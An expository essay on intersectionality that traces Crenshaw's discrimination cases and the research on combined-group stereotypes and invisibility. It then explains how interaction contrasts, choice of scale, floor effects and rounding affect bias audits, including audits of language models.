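# Intersectionality, non-additive harm and the measurement of AI bias

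## The court cases behind intersectionality and the basic terms

Intersectionality is a way of studying how race, sex, class and other social categories combine in the lives of people who belong to several disadvantaged categories. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named the idea in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). Crenshaw based the argument on three American lawsuits that Black women brought against their employers. Judges knew how to handle claims of race discrimination and claims of sex discrimination, but they had trouble with claims that involved both.

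### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

In 1975 five Black women sued General Motors and the United Automobile Workers union over layoffs at the company's St. Louis assembly plant. They relied mainly on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal statute against job discrimination. Under the union contract, the most recently hired workers were laid off first. Crenshaw reports that General Motors hired no Black women before 1964 and that all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a recession. The layoff rule did not mention race or sex, but the plaintiffs argued that it continued the effects of the earlier exclusion, because Black women could not build up seniority while the company refused to hire them.

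The Eighth Circuit's 1977 ruling on appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*, includes the hiring record. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired six Black women as hourly production workers in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973 it had 155 Black women among roughly 8,500 employees, in a metropolitan area where Black women made up nearly 22% of the population. The layoffs of January 1974 cut the workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378, and every Black woman except the janitor lost her job.

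The trial judge refused to hear a claim on behalf of Black women specifically. The judge ruled that the plaintiffs could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both", because a combined claim would create a "super-remedy" that the drafters of the statute had not intended. The judge then considered the race and sex claims separately.

On sex discrimination, the judge reasoned that General Motors had employed women for years before the 1964 Act, so the seniority system had no earlier sex discrimination to perpetuate, but those women were white. Until May 1970, the company kept women off the assembly line except where it could send them home after nine hours, the longest working day Missouri law allowed them. Some women worked in the cushion room, which made seats and upholstery, but none of them were Black. The judge gave other reasons, including the company's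 reliance on state law, but he rejected the Black women's complaint partly because the company had employed white women.

The judge thought the race claim was viable and wanted to join it to *Mosley v. General Motors*, a race discrimination suit already under way against the company. The plaintiffs objected that their claim was not purely about race and that merging the cases would defeat the purpose of their suit. The judge in *Mosley* refused to take the claim, and the first judge dismissed the whole action.

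Crenshaw calls this approach a single-axis framework. Single-axis analysis examines discrimination by one category at a time, such as race alone or sex alone. A combined group is made up of people who share a value on each of two or more categories, such as Black women. Crenshaw argues that single-axis analysis lets white women's experience define sex discrimination and Black men's experience define race discrimination. The law then protects Black women only as far as their experience matches one or the other.

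The trial judge worried that if Black women could sue as a class of their own, new protected classes might multiply by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Crenshaw replies that courts already accept combined claims from white men. A white man who sues for "reverse discrimination" cannot show pure race discrimination, because the employer has not mistreated white women, or pure sex discrimination, because it has not mistreated Black men. Under the reasoning in *DeGraffenreid*, he should lose both claims, yet Crenshaw found no court that had rejected a white man's case on that ground. Her reply shows a double standard, but it does not reduce the number of possible combinations.

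*DeGraffenreid* was also not settled law. The Eighth Circuit judges wrote that they did "not subscribe entirely" to the trial judge's reasoning. They instead upheld the dismissal of the Title VII claims because the Supreme Court had just ruled that the statute protects neutral seniority systems even when these prolong the effects of past discrimination. They sent part of the case back to the trial court. Crenshaw acknowledges that other courts had held that Title VII protects Black women, as the Fifth Circuit did in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* in 1980.

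### Moore v. Hughes Helicopters and Payne v. Travenol

Tommie Moore, a Black woman who worked for a helicopter manufacturer in California, alleged that the company passed over Black women for supervisory positions and its best-paid craft jobs. She sued under the theory of disparate impact, which lets a plaintiff win without proving intent if statistics show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Her case therefore depended on head counts, which the Ninth Circuit's *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, Inc., a Div. of Summa Corp* (1983) reports in full.

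| | First-level supervisors, January 1976 | First-level supervisors, June 1979 | Top six labor grades, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 43 (76.8%) | 64 (70.3%) | 339 (77.9%) |
| Black men | 5 (8.9%) | 10 (10.9%) | 35 (8.0%) |
| White women | 1 (1.8%) | 3 (3.3%) | 6 (1.4%) |
| Black women | 0 | 2 (2.2%) | 0 |
| Everyone, including groups not listed | 56 | 91 | 435 |

Moore could not use the very large gap between men and women. The trial court refused to let her represent white women because her complaint to the federal employment commission alleged discrimination against her as a Black woman, never simply as a woman. It also refused to let her represent Black men, partly because she had testified that she did not think the company discriminated against them in choosing supervisors. She could therefore use only statistics on Black women.

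Black women averaged 4.9% of the bargaining unit over the period. The same share of the 91 supervisors would have been four or five people, but only two were Black women. Crenshaw reports that the judges would not find discrimination in a shortfall that two more promotions would have eliminated.

By the same measure, the company would have had about 21 Black women in the top labor grades, but it had none. The judges, however, counted only Black women qualified for the work, and they cited figures for the Los Angeles area in which Black women held 0.2% of comparable jobs. At that rate, the company would have had fewer than one. The verdict depended on the comparison pool as well as the size of the group, and a pool of people already in skilled jobs will include few Black women if other employers have also kept them out.

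*Payne v. Travenol* went better for the plaintiffs. Travenol ran a pharmaceutical plant in Cleveland, Mississippi. According to the Fifth Circuit (1982), the plant employed no Black workers until the Navy's affirmative action office pressed it to hire them in 1964 or 1965. Until 1968, it had the state employment service send only men for material handler jobs and only women for lower-paid assembler jobs. Two Black women and one Black man sued in 1972 on behalf of all Black employees and applicants. The man later withdrew for religious reasons, the women added a claim of sex discrimination, and the trial court then excluded Black men from the class. The court reasoned that the women wanted to prove that the company favored men at their expense, so their interests conflicted with those of Black men.

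The women won. The court found discrimination by race and by sex but excluded Black men from the remedy. The appeal judges upheld the exclusion, though they warned that courts "should not lightly reject" a Black woman's bid to represent all Black people and all women. If an employer favors white men over everybody else, they wrote, nothing inherently prevents her from representing both groups. Crenshaw objects that the case forces Black women to choose between describing the sex discrimination they face, which risks their right to represent Black men, and staying silent about it in solidarity with them.

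### The four forms of discrimination

Crenshaw saw that these criticisms could look inconsistent. She faulted the judge in *DeGraffenreid* for treating Black women as no different from white women, but faulted the judges in *Moore* and *Payne* for treating them as too different to speak for anyone else.

On page 149 of the article, Crenshaw explains that the harm to Black women can take different forms. Sometimes they experience discrimination in ways similar to white women, and sometimes in ways very similar to Black men. Often they experience what she calls double-discrimination, the combined effects of practices that discriminate by race and practices that discriminate by sex. And sometimes they experience discrimination specifically "as Black women", which she distinguishes from "the sum of race and sex discrimination".

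The facts of the lawsuits illustrate each of these. General Motors had height and weight requirements for production workers that, by its own account, may have reduced the hiring of women, and such a rule would keep out Black and white women alike. Travenol had an all-white workforce before the mid-1960s, which shut out Black women just as it did Black men. Once the plant began hiring Black workers, a Black woman could face double-discrimination there, first through racial bias in hiring and then, if she was hired, through placement in the lower-paid job because of her sex. The cushion room comes closest to discrimination against Black women as such, because the plant had jobs for women but Black women did not get them.

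Only the last of these goes beyond addition. Double-discrimination is two harms added together, and Crenshaw says it happens "often", while the others happen "sometimes". So a study in which Black women's disadvantage exactly equals a race gap plus a sex gap does not contradict the theory. A study in which Black women fare worst also does not prove that the harm is non-additive, since two unrelated biases would produce the same ranking.

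Crenshaw is less careful on page 140, where she writes that "the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism", which sounds like a claim about every case. The passage on page 149 is more exact and fits the lawsuits better, but it is harder to refute. It allows for both additive and non-additive harm, so no single result can count against it. Researchers can still ask how often each kind of harm occurs, and where.

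The legal problem does not depend on the arithmetic. If Hughes Helicopters had been biased against women of every race, Moore would have suffered ordinary sex discrimination, provable from the figures for all women. She would still have lost, because the court would not let her use those figures.

The article uses two related analogies. The better known one compares discrimination to traffic through a crossroads. An accident there can be caused by a car coming from any direction, or by cars from several directions at once, and when the skid marks do not show which driver was at fault, the tendency is to hold no driver responsible. In the other analogy, which concerns who gets help, Crenshaw pictures disadvantaged people in a basement standing on one another's shoulders, with those who have the most disadvantages at the bottom and those who have only one touching the ceiling. The people upstairs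 open a hatch for anyone who can say that "but for" the ceiling they would be in the room above. Usually only people with one disadvantage can climb through, and the rest stay below.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Smith (2013) points out that Black women had described the same experience since the time of slavery, under names such as "interlocking oppressions" and "simultaneous oppressions". In the pamphlet *Double Jeopardy*, the activist Frances Beale (1969; also spelled Beal) wrote of the double burden of race and sex and the economic exploitation that came with it. The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists in Boston, argued in a 1977 statement that racial, sexual, heterosexual and class oppression interlock. In *Multiple Jeopardy, Multiple Consciousness*, the sociologist Deborah King (1988) objected that most writers who used Beale's phrase treated the discriminations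 as "merely additive", as if the total were racism plus sexism plus classism. King proposed multiplying them instead and gave slavery as the example: enslaved women did the same labor and suffered the same beatings as enslaved men, but slaveholders also raped them and profited from the children they bore. Explaining how two categories produce such a harm is a separate problem from deciding how to count it.

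### Additive predictions, fairness metrics and bias audits

An additive prediction is the outcome a combined group would have if the effects of its separate categories were summed. King's income table provides an example. In 1984, the median income was $16,467 for white men, $9,448 for Black men, $6,949 for white women and $6,164 for Black women. Black men's median was therefore $7,019 below white men's, and white women's was $9,518 below. Subtracting both gaps from white men's median gives a prediction of about minus $70 for Black women. Their actual median was far higher, though it was still the lowest of the four.

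These figures cover everyone aged fifteen or over, so they mix rates of pay with how many people had paid work and for how many hours. They are no evidence that employers treated Black women gently. But they do show that coming last and doing worse than the sum are different things, and that a combined group can depart from the additive prediction in either direction. King noticed something similar in census data for 1979, in which Black women with a bachelor's degree had a higher median income than white women with one, $10,692 against $9,134. King concluded that the weight of race, sex and class varies with the outcome under study. (The formula for a departure from the sum comes later, and so does the choice of scale, on which the answer can depend.)

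The same problem of comparison now arises with software, including language models. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write documents or assess a job application. A bias audit is a systematic test of whether a software system treats groups differently. For instance, an auditor might give a model many copies of one application that differ only in the applicant's stated race and sex, and compare the scores. The result is usually a fairness metric, a number that summarizes how unequally the system treats groups.

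The figures from Hughes Helicopters give a crude fairness metric of this kind. In June 1979 Black women made up 5.95% of the bargaining unit but held only 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts, a little over a third of their share of the unit. That ratio is low enough to raise suspicion, but it doesn't show whether the company held Black women back as women, as Black people, on both counts separately, or as Black women in particular. To distinguish these possibilities, an auditor also needs the figures for white women, Black men and white men.

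## How two categories can produce a harm that neither produces alone

An auditor with figures for all four groups can detect a departure from the additive prediction, which statisticians call an interaction. The auditor cannot tell from the figures what caused it, and scholars have proposed several explanations that lead to quite different expectations. The combined group might suffer more of a harm that other groups also suffer. It might suffer a different kind of harm, one that neither category produces alone. Or the harm might go unrecorded, which can make the group look well treated.

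### Rules written with someone else in mind

In *Mapping the Margins*, Crenshaw (1991) turned from employment law to violence against women, drawing partly on a brief field study of shelters in minority neighborhoods of Los Angeles. One of her examples is an immigration rule. A person who came to the United States to marry a citizen or permanent resident had to stay married for two years before applying for permanent residence, and both spouses then had to file the application together. Congress wanted to stop sham marriages, but the rule also gave violent husbands control over their wives' legal status. A woman who left risked deportation, so many stayed. The director of a San Francisco shelter described a Chinese woman whose husband beat her more harshly as she got closer to permanent residence and threatened to call immigration officials if she disobeyed him.

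In 1990 Congress added a waiver for battered spouses. A wife could support her claim with reports from police, medical staff, psychologists, school officials or social service agencies. But Crenshaw quotes a family counselor who described immigrant wives who lived with several generations of relatives and had no privacy on the telephone and no chance to leave the house. A woman in that position was unlikely to have any of these reports. The waiver also did nothing for women married to undocumented workers. Crenshaw concludes that wives with money and connections could use the waiver, and that those least able to use it were most likely to be women of color.

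Crenshaw's other main case concerns a Latina in New York who fled her home with her teenage son because her husband had threatened to kill them both. Most shelters would not take the boy, and the two lived on the streets for two days. A hotline counselor then found a shelter that accepted mothers with sons, but the staff turned the woman down because she spoke limited English and could not take part in the compulsory support group. She replied that she understood English if people spoke slowly. Her son agreed to interpret, but the staff objected that using him would victimize her further. She was mugged twice while on the streets. After several more calls the shelter agreed to admit her, but by then she had stopped calling the hotline, and its staff never learned what happened to her.

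Limited English does not by itself put a woman in danger at home, and this shelter did not turn women away just for being in danger. If the effects of the two problems simply added up, a woman with both would still be safe. A rule that harms only people who meet two conditions must show up in the data as an interaction if somebody records what happens to those people, but often nobody does. Crenshaw cites a researcher who acknowledged that language difficulties had kept an unknown number of minority women out of a survey of battered women. Most statistics also sort people by race and sex, not by language and danger at home. They would show a weaker interaction here, because they would average the women the rule shut out with many it did not affect.

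The shelter's refusal exposed the woman to more of a danger that any battered wife faces. The marriage rule created a different kind of danger, because a husband could use the threat of deportation against an immigrant wife but not against a wife born in the country.

This kind of harm can happen without anyone intending it. Crenshaw reports that funders expected rape crisis centers to spend a good share of their money on counselors who went to court with victims, although the courts were less likely to pursue a case when the victim was a woman of color. The director of the Rosa Parks Shelter, which served Black women in Los Angeles, often had trouble with funders because her counselors went to court less often than average. Counselors in minority neighborhoods spent hours finding housing for the women who called, which funders classed as "information and referral" and paid little for.

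### Stereotypes of a combined group

People also hold beliefs about combined groups that they do not hold about the larger groups. The psychologists Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau tested this in *An Intersectional Analysis of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2013). They asked 627 American undergraduates to write down ten attributes in the cultural stereotype of a group. Each student received one of seventeen groups, which was either an ethnic group such as Latinos, a gender, or a combination such as Latina women. If stereotypes were additive, every attribute listed for Black women would also be listed for Black people or for women.

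Twelve of the fifteen attributes that students most often gave for Black men were also among the top fifteen for Black people in general. For Black women, only five were. *Sexism and Stereotypes*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, adds the example of Middle Eastern women. Students described them as quiet, family oriented and housewives, but did not give those attributes for Middle Eastern people in general or for Middle Eastern men.

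These counts overstate the case a little. Ten of the fifteen attributes of Black women are missing from the list for Black people, but some of those ten may come from the list for women, in which case addition would predict them. "Quiet" and "housewife" sound like ideas about women of any ethnicity. The lists also stop at fifteen, so an attribute in sixteenth place counts as absent. Still, according to the textbook, students gave some attributes for the combinations that they gave for neither the ethnic groups nor the sexes.

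*The gendered nature of Muslim and Christian stereotypes in the United States* compared stereotypes of combined groups, such as Muslim women, with stereotypes of both larger groups, in this case Muslims and women. Participants named between 78 and 96 traits for each group. They called Muslim women "oppressed", "mistreated", "quiet" and "meek", words that did not appear in the stereotypes of Muslims or of women. They also called Christian men "honest", "brave" and "misogynistic", words that did not appear in the stereotypes of Christians or of men. Dominant groups therefore have unique stereotypes too, and unique stereotypes are not always hostile.

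The philosopher Sara Bernstein gives an example of such a stereotype leading to harm in *The Metaphysics of Intersectionality* (2020). When the Nigerian novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie entered a hotel in her hometown, staff stopped and questioned her. Adichie explains that people assume a Nigerian woman who enters a hotel alone is a sex worker, because they think she could not be a guest paying for her own room, while nobody bothers a man who does the same. The comparison with men shows sex discrimination. To show that being Nigerian also mattered, one would want to know how the staff treated foreign women who arrived alone.

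A stereotype of this sort is a difference in kind, but it will not always appear as an interaction. Researchers who count how often people call a group "oppressed" will find an interaction almost by definition. They may not find one in hiring or pay, because some beliefs unique to a combined group can hurt its members while others help them, and the effects can cancel out.

### People who are typical of neither group

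In Ghavami and Peplau's study, the general picture of a Black person was close to the picture of a Black man. The textbook reports the same tendency for the other ethnic groups. In 2008, the psychologists Valerie Purdie-Vaughns and Richard Eibach had already proposed a theory based on this asymmetry, which they called intersectional invisibility. They argue that in cultures that treat men, the ethnic majority and heterosexuals as the standard, people picture a typical member of a disadvantaged group as differing from that standard in only one way. They therefore tend to picture a Black person as a man and a woman as white. A Black woman fits neither picture, so others are more likely to overlook her, forget what she said or leave her out when they write history or campaign for "women" or "Black people".

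The theory also covers men. In *Intersectional invisibility*, Sternberg, Badea and colleagues ran three experiments in which a total of 397 participants had to remember statements by various people, including North African gay men. Participants made more errors about these men's statements when they personally believed that being gay and being North African do not go together. So whether people forget someone with two stigmatized identities depends largely on whether they find the pairing odd, not just on the identities themselves.

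Crenshaw describes something similar in an episode of the TV program *48 Hours* about domestic violence. The program presented seven abused women. It interviewed six of them, all white, at some length, along with their friends and relatives, and told viewers at the end what had become of them. The seventh, a Black woman, appeared without a name, first in photographs of her beaten face and then in footage of a hearing with her features electronically altered. Viewers never learned why she did not want to testify. A count of the women on screen would have included her, but Crenshaw argues that being included in this way is at least as disempowering as being left out.

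Invisibility mainly produces harm that no one records. A manager who never thinks of Black women for promotion may not single them out for reprimands either, and a count of reprimands would then make them look advantaged. The theory implies an interaction in memory tests, where people should make more errors about Black women than we would expect from their errors about Black men and about white women. In statistics on complaints or punishments, the interaction could be missing or reversed.

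### Categories that shape each other

All of these explanations treat "Black" and "woman" as separate categories that then combine. The philosopher Elizabeth Spelman attacked that assumption in *Inessential Woman* (1988). One of her examples is Aristotle, who held that a slave has no capacity to deliberate and that a woman has the capacity but without authority. A female slave cannot fit both descriptions. Spelman infers that by "women" Aristotle meant free women, so the difference he saw between the sexes existed only among free people. Adding that difference to the condition of slaves would therefore misdescribe female slaves.

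The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins applied this idea to whole societies in *Black Feminist Thought* (1990). She uses the term "matrix of domination" for the way a society organizes racism, sexism and class oppression into one interlocking system. The system operates in individual lives, in the culture of communities and in institutions such as schools and workplaces. Most people are privileged in some respects and oppressed in others. On this view, gender has no general effect to which an effect of race could be added, because what it means to be a woman already depends on race and class.

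Psychologists have found a modest version of this in the laboratory. In *Gendered Races*, which adapted an old method, some participants rated how feminine or masculine each attribute on a list was, and others assigned attributes from the same list to ethnic groups. Compared with the stereotype of white people, the stereotype of Asians was more feminine and that of Black people more masculine. In a later experiment, participants filling a leadership position that called for masculine qualities were more likely to choose a Black applicant than a white one, and less likely to choose an Asian one. An apparent effect of race on hiring can therefore partly reflect beliefs about gender, even when every applicant is a man. However, the method depends on rating an attribute's femininity separately from anyone's ethnicity, which would make little sense if gender and ethnicity could not be told apart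 at all.

When two categories shape each other, the harm differs in kind between groups, but there may be no statistical interaction. Suppose employers keep white wives out of paid work and steer Black women into domestic service, and the women of each race end up earning $5,000 less than the men of that race. The sex gap is the same size in both groups, so the interaction is zero, even though the gaps have different causes.

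### Causal and metaphysical readings

Philosophers disagree about what sort of claim intersectionality is. Liam Kofi Bright, Daniel Malinsky and Morgan Thompson argued in 2016 that many of its typical statements are claims about causes, which researchers can draw as graphs and then test. In such a graph, arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow from sex to salary means that changing an employee's sex, or the employer's belief about it, would change the salary. An intersectional claim would be that this effect depends on race. For example, the change from man to woman might lower a Black employee's salary more than a white employee's, or it might set off a process that exists for only one of them.

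Some people object that race and sex cannot be causes, since nobody can change a person's race and keep the rest of that person's life fixed. Experimenters avoid part of this problem by changing only the name on a job application. This tests how an employer's belief about an applicant's race affects the response to that application, but it does not measure the much larger effects of a lifetime of being treated as Black.

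Bernstein asks what theorists mean when they call race and gender inseparable. They cannot mean that nobody can think of the two apart, because a Black woman can wonder how her life would have gone had she been a man. They also cannot mean that one never occurs without the other, because many women are not Black. Bernstein also rejects the idea that "Black" and "woman" vanish into the combination like eggs into a cake. Black women are still Black and women, and feminists want to talk about obstacles that all women face.

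Bernstein considers two remaining options. The weaker one is that the categories stay separate but interact, and Bernstein grants that this accounts for what happened to Adichie at the hotel. The stronger one, which Bernstein prefers, is that the combined category comes first in the order of explanation. Most people would say that a circle comes before its two halves, because the halves are just one way of dividing it. In the same way, Bernstein argues, being a Black woman explains being Black and being a woman, and not the other way round. For example, Bernstein thinks the racist norms about Black women's hair make most sense as norms for Black women as such, and that they also reveal something about the norms for Black people and for women.

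The main argument against the weaker option is that it would exclude theorists such as María Lugones, who holds that systems of oppression literally constitute one another. That is a good reason to think the weaker option fails to describe the literature, but it does not show that Lugones is right. The hair norms do not show this either, since a causal process that acts only on Black women would explain them equally well. No set of outcomes could refute the stronger option, which is compatible even with harms that add up exactly.

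The claim that gender cannot be understood apart from race also invites a regress. If it is true, it is hard to see how Black womanhood could be understood apart from class, age or disability, and the argument can continue until every category contains a single person. The philosophers Gasdaglis and Madva worry that problems like this arise whenever scholars treat intersectionality as a general hypothesis about social kinds, oppression or experience. They would instead treat it as an ideal that guides researchers to look continually for categories they have missed. Bernstein stops the regress by arguing that the most specific category is not always the one that explains most, but researchers must then go back to comparing groups to find out which one does.

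### Whether the theory can be wrong

Treating intersectionality as an instruction revives the complaint that it rules nothing out, because an instruction cannot be refuted and intersectionality allows for both additive and non-additive harms. In *The Metaphysics of Intersectionality Revisited*, Lawford-Smith and Phelan (2022) note that the idea appears in the agreed conclusions of a United Nations commission, but they find its exact meaning less clear.

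A related objection is that ordinary concepts of discrimination already cover these cases. A shelter that turns away Spanish speakers discriminates by language, and a hotel that questions women but lets men through discriminates by sex. I think this is largely right about the wrongs themselves, since one can condemn both without a theory of combined categories. But the ordinary concepts don't help much with designing remedies. Congress recognized that the marriage rule trapped battered wives and passed a waiver open to all of them. The waiver still failed many of the women who needed it most, because its drafters had not considered who could get a police report or a doctor's affidavit.

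The separate mechanisms of intersectionality do rule out some outcomes, though the complaint that the theory rules out none is fair if we treat it as a single claim about total harm.

| Mechanism | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Changing the rule, for instance by hiring bilingual staff, helps the combined group far more than anyone else | The combined group's disadvantage stays the same after the change |
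| Combined stereotypes | People name traits for the combined group that they name for neither larger group, and treat its members accordingly | Every common trait comes from one of the larger groups |
| Invisibility | Observers forget or omit members of the combined group more often, above all when they find the pairing odd | Observers remember them as well as anyone else |
| Mutual shaping | The content of beliefs about women, or of their treatment, changes with race | Sexism takes the same form in every racial group |

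The table helps only if researchers choose which row applies before they see the data. If they choose afterwards, they can explain any large penalty by a stereotype and any small one by invisibility, without having predicted either. *Intersectional stereotypes*, which examines how beliefs about white, Black and Arab women change with the women's age, is more careful because it compares competing accounts and acknowledges that much of the work is exploratory. Mutual shaping is harder to test than the other mechanisms. Researchers can check whether sexism takes different forms in different groups, but finding that it does would not establish the stronger claim that race and gender constitute each other.

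### When a second category reduces a penalty

Sometimes a second disadvantaged category reduces the disadvantage. The Conversation's *Intersectionality* describes research in which the psychologists Monica Biernat and Amanda Sesko had undergraduates evaluate fictitious computer engineers. The students favored men over women when the engineers were white but not when they were Black, and they rated Black women about the same as white men. The article also mentions a national experiment in which science faculty answered emails from Hispanic women more often than those from Hispanic men, but favored men among white students.

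Wilson et al. (2017) found a similar pattern in judgments of leadership, where participants rated gay Black men above both straight Black men and gay white men. Adding or multiplying two penalties cannot produce that result. Stereotypes that offset each other can, because an observer who expects Black men to be aggressive and gay men to be gentle may see a gay Black man as neither too aggressive nor too gentle.

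Social dominance theory predicts that minority men, not minority women, will usually fare worst. Jim Sidanius and Felicia Pratto, the psychologists who developed it, argue that conflict between groups is mainly conflict between men. Men of the dominant group see the men of a subordinate group as rivals and direct most of their hostility at them. Under this "subordinate male target hypothesis", women still suffer from sexism, but the gap between Black and white men should be larger than the gap between Black and white women, especially in punishments such as imprisonment and police violence. This is also an interaction between race and gender, but in the opposite direction from the one people usually associate with intersectionality.

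King's income figures fit this pattern, with a racial gap about nine times as large among men as among women. But they only weakly support the hypothesis, because white women's median income was already so low that Black women's could not be much lower.

Intersectional invisibility also implies that minority women escape some of the hostility that minority men face, so a finding that Black men receive the harshest treatment fits both theories. Researchers have to look at the cause to tell the theories apart. If rivalry is the cause, men should be treated more harshly the stronger or more threatening they seem. If invisibility is the cause, observers should have trouble remembering Black women even when nobody feels threatened. Adichie's hotel experience fits neither theory well, because the staff noticed her at once and let the men walk in.

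## What it means in numbers for a harm to exceed the sum

To test whether a combined group departs from the additive prediction, a researcher first has to calculate that prediction, and there is more than one way to do so. Suppose researchers send employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which suggests a race and a sex, and count the callbacks. The callback rates below are fictional.

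| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 40% |
| Black | 40% | to be observed |

### Main effects and the interaction contrast

Among white applicants, a woman's name lowers the callback rate by ten percentage points. Among men, a Black name also lowers it by ten. If the two effects add, Black women's callback rate should be 50 − 10 − 10 = 30%, where 50% is the rate for white men.

The interaction contrast measures how far the real figure is from that prediction. It takes the outcome for people in both categories, subtracts the outcome for each category alone, and adds back the outcome for people in neither. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Attributing Effects to Interactions*, write it as p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, where each 1 marks the presence of a factor. In this example:

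contrast = Black women − Black men − white women + white men

If employers call back 30% of Black women, the contrast is 30 − 40 − 40 + 50 = 0. Black women fare worst, but two separate biases account for their whole disadvantage. If employers call back only 20%, the contrast is −10, so their callback rate is ten points below the additive prediction. The contrast also equals the race gap among men minus the race gap among women, which in the second case is 10 − 20 = −10.

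A main effect is the average of such gaps. With Black women at 20%, the main effect of race is 15 points, the average of 10 and 20, and the main effect of sex is also 15. A negative contrast is bad when the outcome is a callback, but good when it is an error or an arrest.

### Differences, ratios and odds

The same table supports a different prediction if the penalties multiply, as King proposed. White women's and Black men's rates are each 80% of white men's 50%, so Black women's rate should be 50% × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32%.

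Researchers often use a third scale, based on odds. The odds of a callback are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one, so a 50% rate means odds of 1 and a 40% rate means odds of two thirds. Each penalty therefore multiplies the odds by two thirds, and both together give odds of four ninths, or a rate of 30.8%. Statisticians usually take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition, and call the result the log-odds scale. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* sets out the formulas for all three scales side by side.

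| Black women's callback rate | Against the sum (30%) | Against the product (32%) | Against log-odds (30.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points worse | 12 points worse | 10.8 points worse |
| 30% | No departure | 2 points worse | 0.8 points worse |
| 31% | 1 point better | 1 point worse | 0.2 points better |

At 20%, Black women do worse than two separate biases would predict, whichever scale is used. At 30%, whether there is an interaction depends on the scale, and at 31%, the direction of the interaction depends on the scale.

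Let *a* be white men's rate, and let *r* and *s* be the two separate penalties. Addition predicts a rate of *a* − *r* − *s* for the combined group. Multiplication predicts (*a* − *r*)(*a* − *s*)/*a*, which equals *a* − *r* − *s* + *rs*/*a*. The predictions differ by *rs*/*a*, here 10 × 10/50 = 2 points, and are equal only if one of the penalties is zero. So when both categories have effects, a group whose rate exactly matches the additive prediction cannot match the multiplicative one. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives the general rule that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one of the two scales.

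With ratios, the answer can also depend on whether researchers count callbacks or rejections. The rejection rates are 50% for white men and 60% for both white women and Black men, so multiplication predicts 60 × 60/50 = 72% for Black women. If employers reject 70% of them, Black women do slightly better than predicted. But their callback rate is then 30%, which is slightly worse than the 40 × 40/50 = 32% that multiplying callback rates predicts. Differences and log-odds avoid this problem because swapping callbacks and rejections only reverses the sign.

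The choice of scale doesn't always matter. In King's income figures, Black women's median was far above the additive prediction and well above the multiplicative prediction of about $3,987.

### Which interactions a change of scale can remove

Ratios and log-odds are only two of the many ways to stretch or compress a scale without changing the order of the values on it. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives a rule from measurement theory about such changes. Suppose a graph has one line for each race, running from men's outcome to women's. If the lines do not cross, some change of scale will remove the interaction. With Black women at 20%, for instance, the interaction disappears on a scale that treats the drop from 40 to 20 as equal to the drop from 50 to 40, though it may be hard to think of a reason to use that scale.

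In a crossover interaction, the effect of one category changes direction depending on another. One example is the science faculty who favored men among white students but women among Hispanic students. No change of scale can remove this reversal, because rescaling always keeps the four groups in the same order.

Suppose employers call back 50% of white men, white women and Black men, but 30% of Black women. On a plot with one line for each race, the lines touch at men and separate at women. The sex gap is zero among white applicants and 20 points among Black applicants. Stretching the scale can change the size of the 20-point gap, but it cannot remove that gap or create one among white applicants. The interaction therefore remains whether the rates are compared as differences, ratios or log-odds.

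### Floors, ceilings and rounded answers

Some interactions arise because an outcome cannot go beyond a limit. If callback rates are 10% for white men and 4% for both white women and Black men, adding the two six-point gaps gives a predicted rate of −2% for Black women. Any real rate will look better than that, even if employers call back no Black women. *Testing Interactions in Multinomial Processing Tree Models* argues against using differences because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so strong main effects force an artificial interaction.

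Cutoffs can create the opposite error. An employer might score applicants out of 100, take ten points off for being a woman and ten for being Black, and call everyone who scores above 60. If a white man, a white woman, a Black man and a Black woman all deserved 75, they would get 75, 65, 65 and 55. Only the Black woman would miss out, so the callback records would show a penalty unique to Black women, even though the employer had only added two prejudices together. *Discourse on measurement* has a similar example from psychology, in which two influences have additive effects on the strength of a memory but interact in their effect on the probability of recall.

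The interaction in the second case is "false" only as a description of the employer's beliefs, because the Black woman really does lose a callback that each of the others receives. A researcher who finds such a pattern learns much more about outcomes than about attitudes.

Rounding causes the same kind of problem when people or language models answer in whole numbers. Suppose a model's underlying rating of a white man is 3.2 on a five-point scale, and each category lowers it by 0.4. The four underlying ratings are 3.2, 2.8, 2.8 and 2.4, which have a contrast of zero, but they round to 3, 3, 3 and 2, which have a contrast of −1. If the white man's rating is 3.6 and the penalties are the same, the underlying ratings are 3.6, 3.2, 3.2 and 2.8. Their contrast is still zero, but they round to 4, 3, 3 and 3, which have a contrast of +1.

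Rounding ratings can make additive data look non-additive. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *LLM GerryMandering* when they built artificial data to test methods of auditing language models. They constructed ratings with no interactions, then rounded them to a four-point or five-point scale. After rounding, about 3 of 738 combined groups in an average dataset departed noticeably from the additive prediction. An auditor who expects only a few interactions could easily mistake these departures for real interactions.

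### Choosing a scale

The best argument for using differences is that they correspond to numbers of people. If 1,000 applications were each sent under all four kinds of name, then at the rates in the first table, 500 would succeed under a white man's name, 400 under a white woman's and 400 under a Black man's. Suppose that every application that succeeds under either of the last two names would also succeed under a white man's. Then 100 of the 500 successes would be lost under a white woman's name and 100 under a Black man's, so at least 300 applications would succeed under both.

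If only 200 succeed under a Black woman's name, at least 100 applicants lose a callback that they would have received as a white woman and also as a Black man. They are rejected specifically "as Black women", in Crenshaw's phrase. A rate of 31% is below the product, but it could occur without any such applicants. A contrast of zero, with Black women at 30%, does not prove that there are none. There could be as many as 100 if the two separate penalties fall on the same applications.

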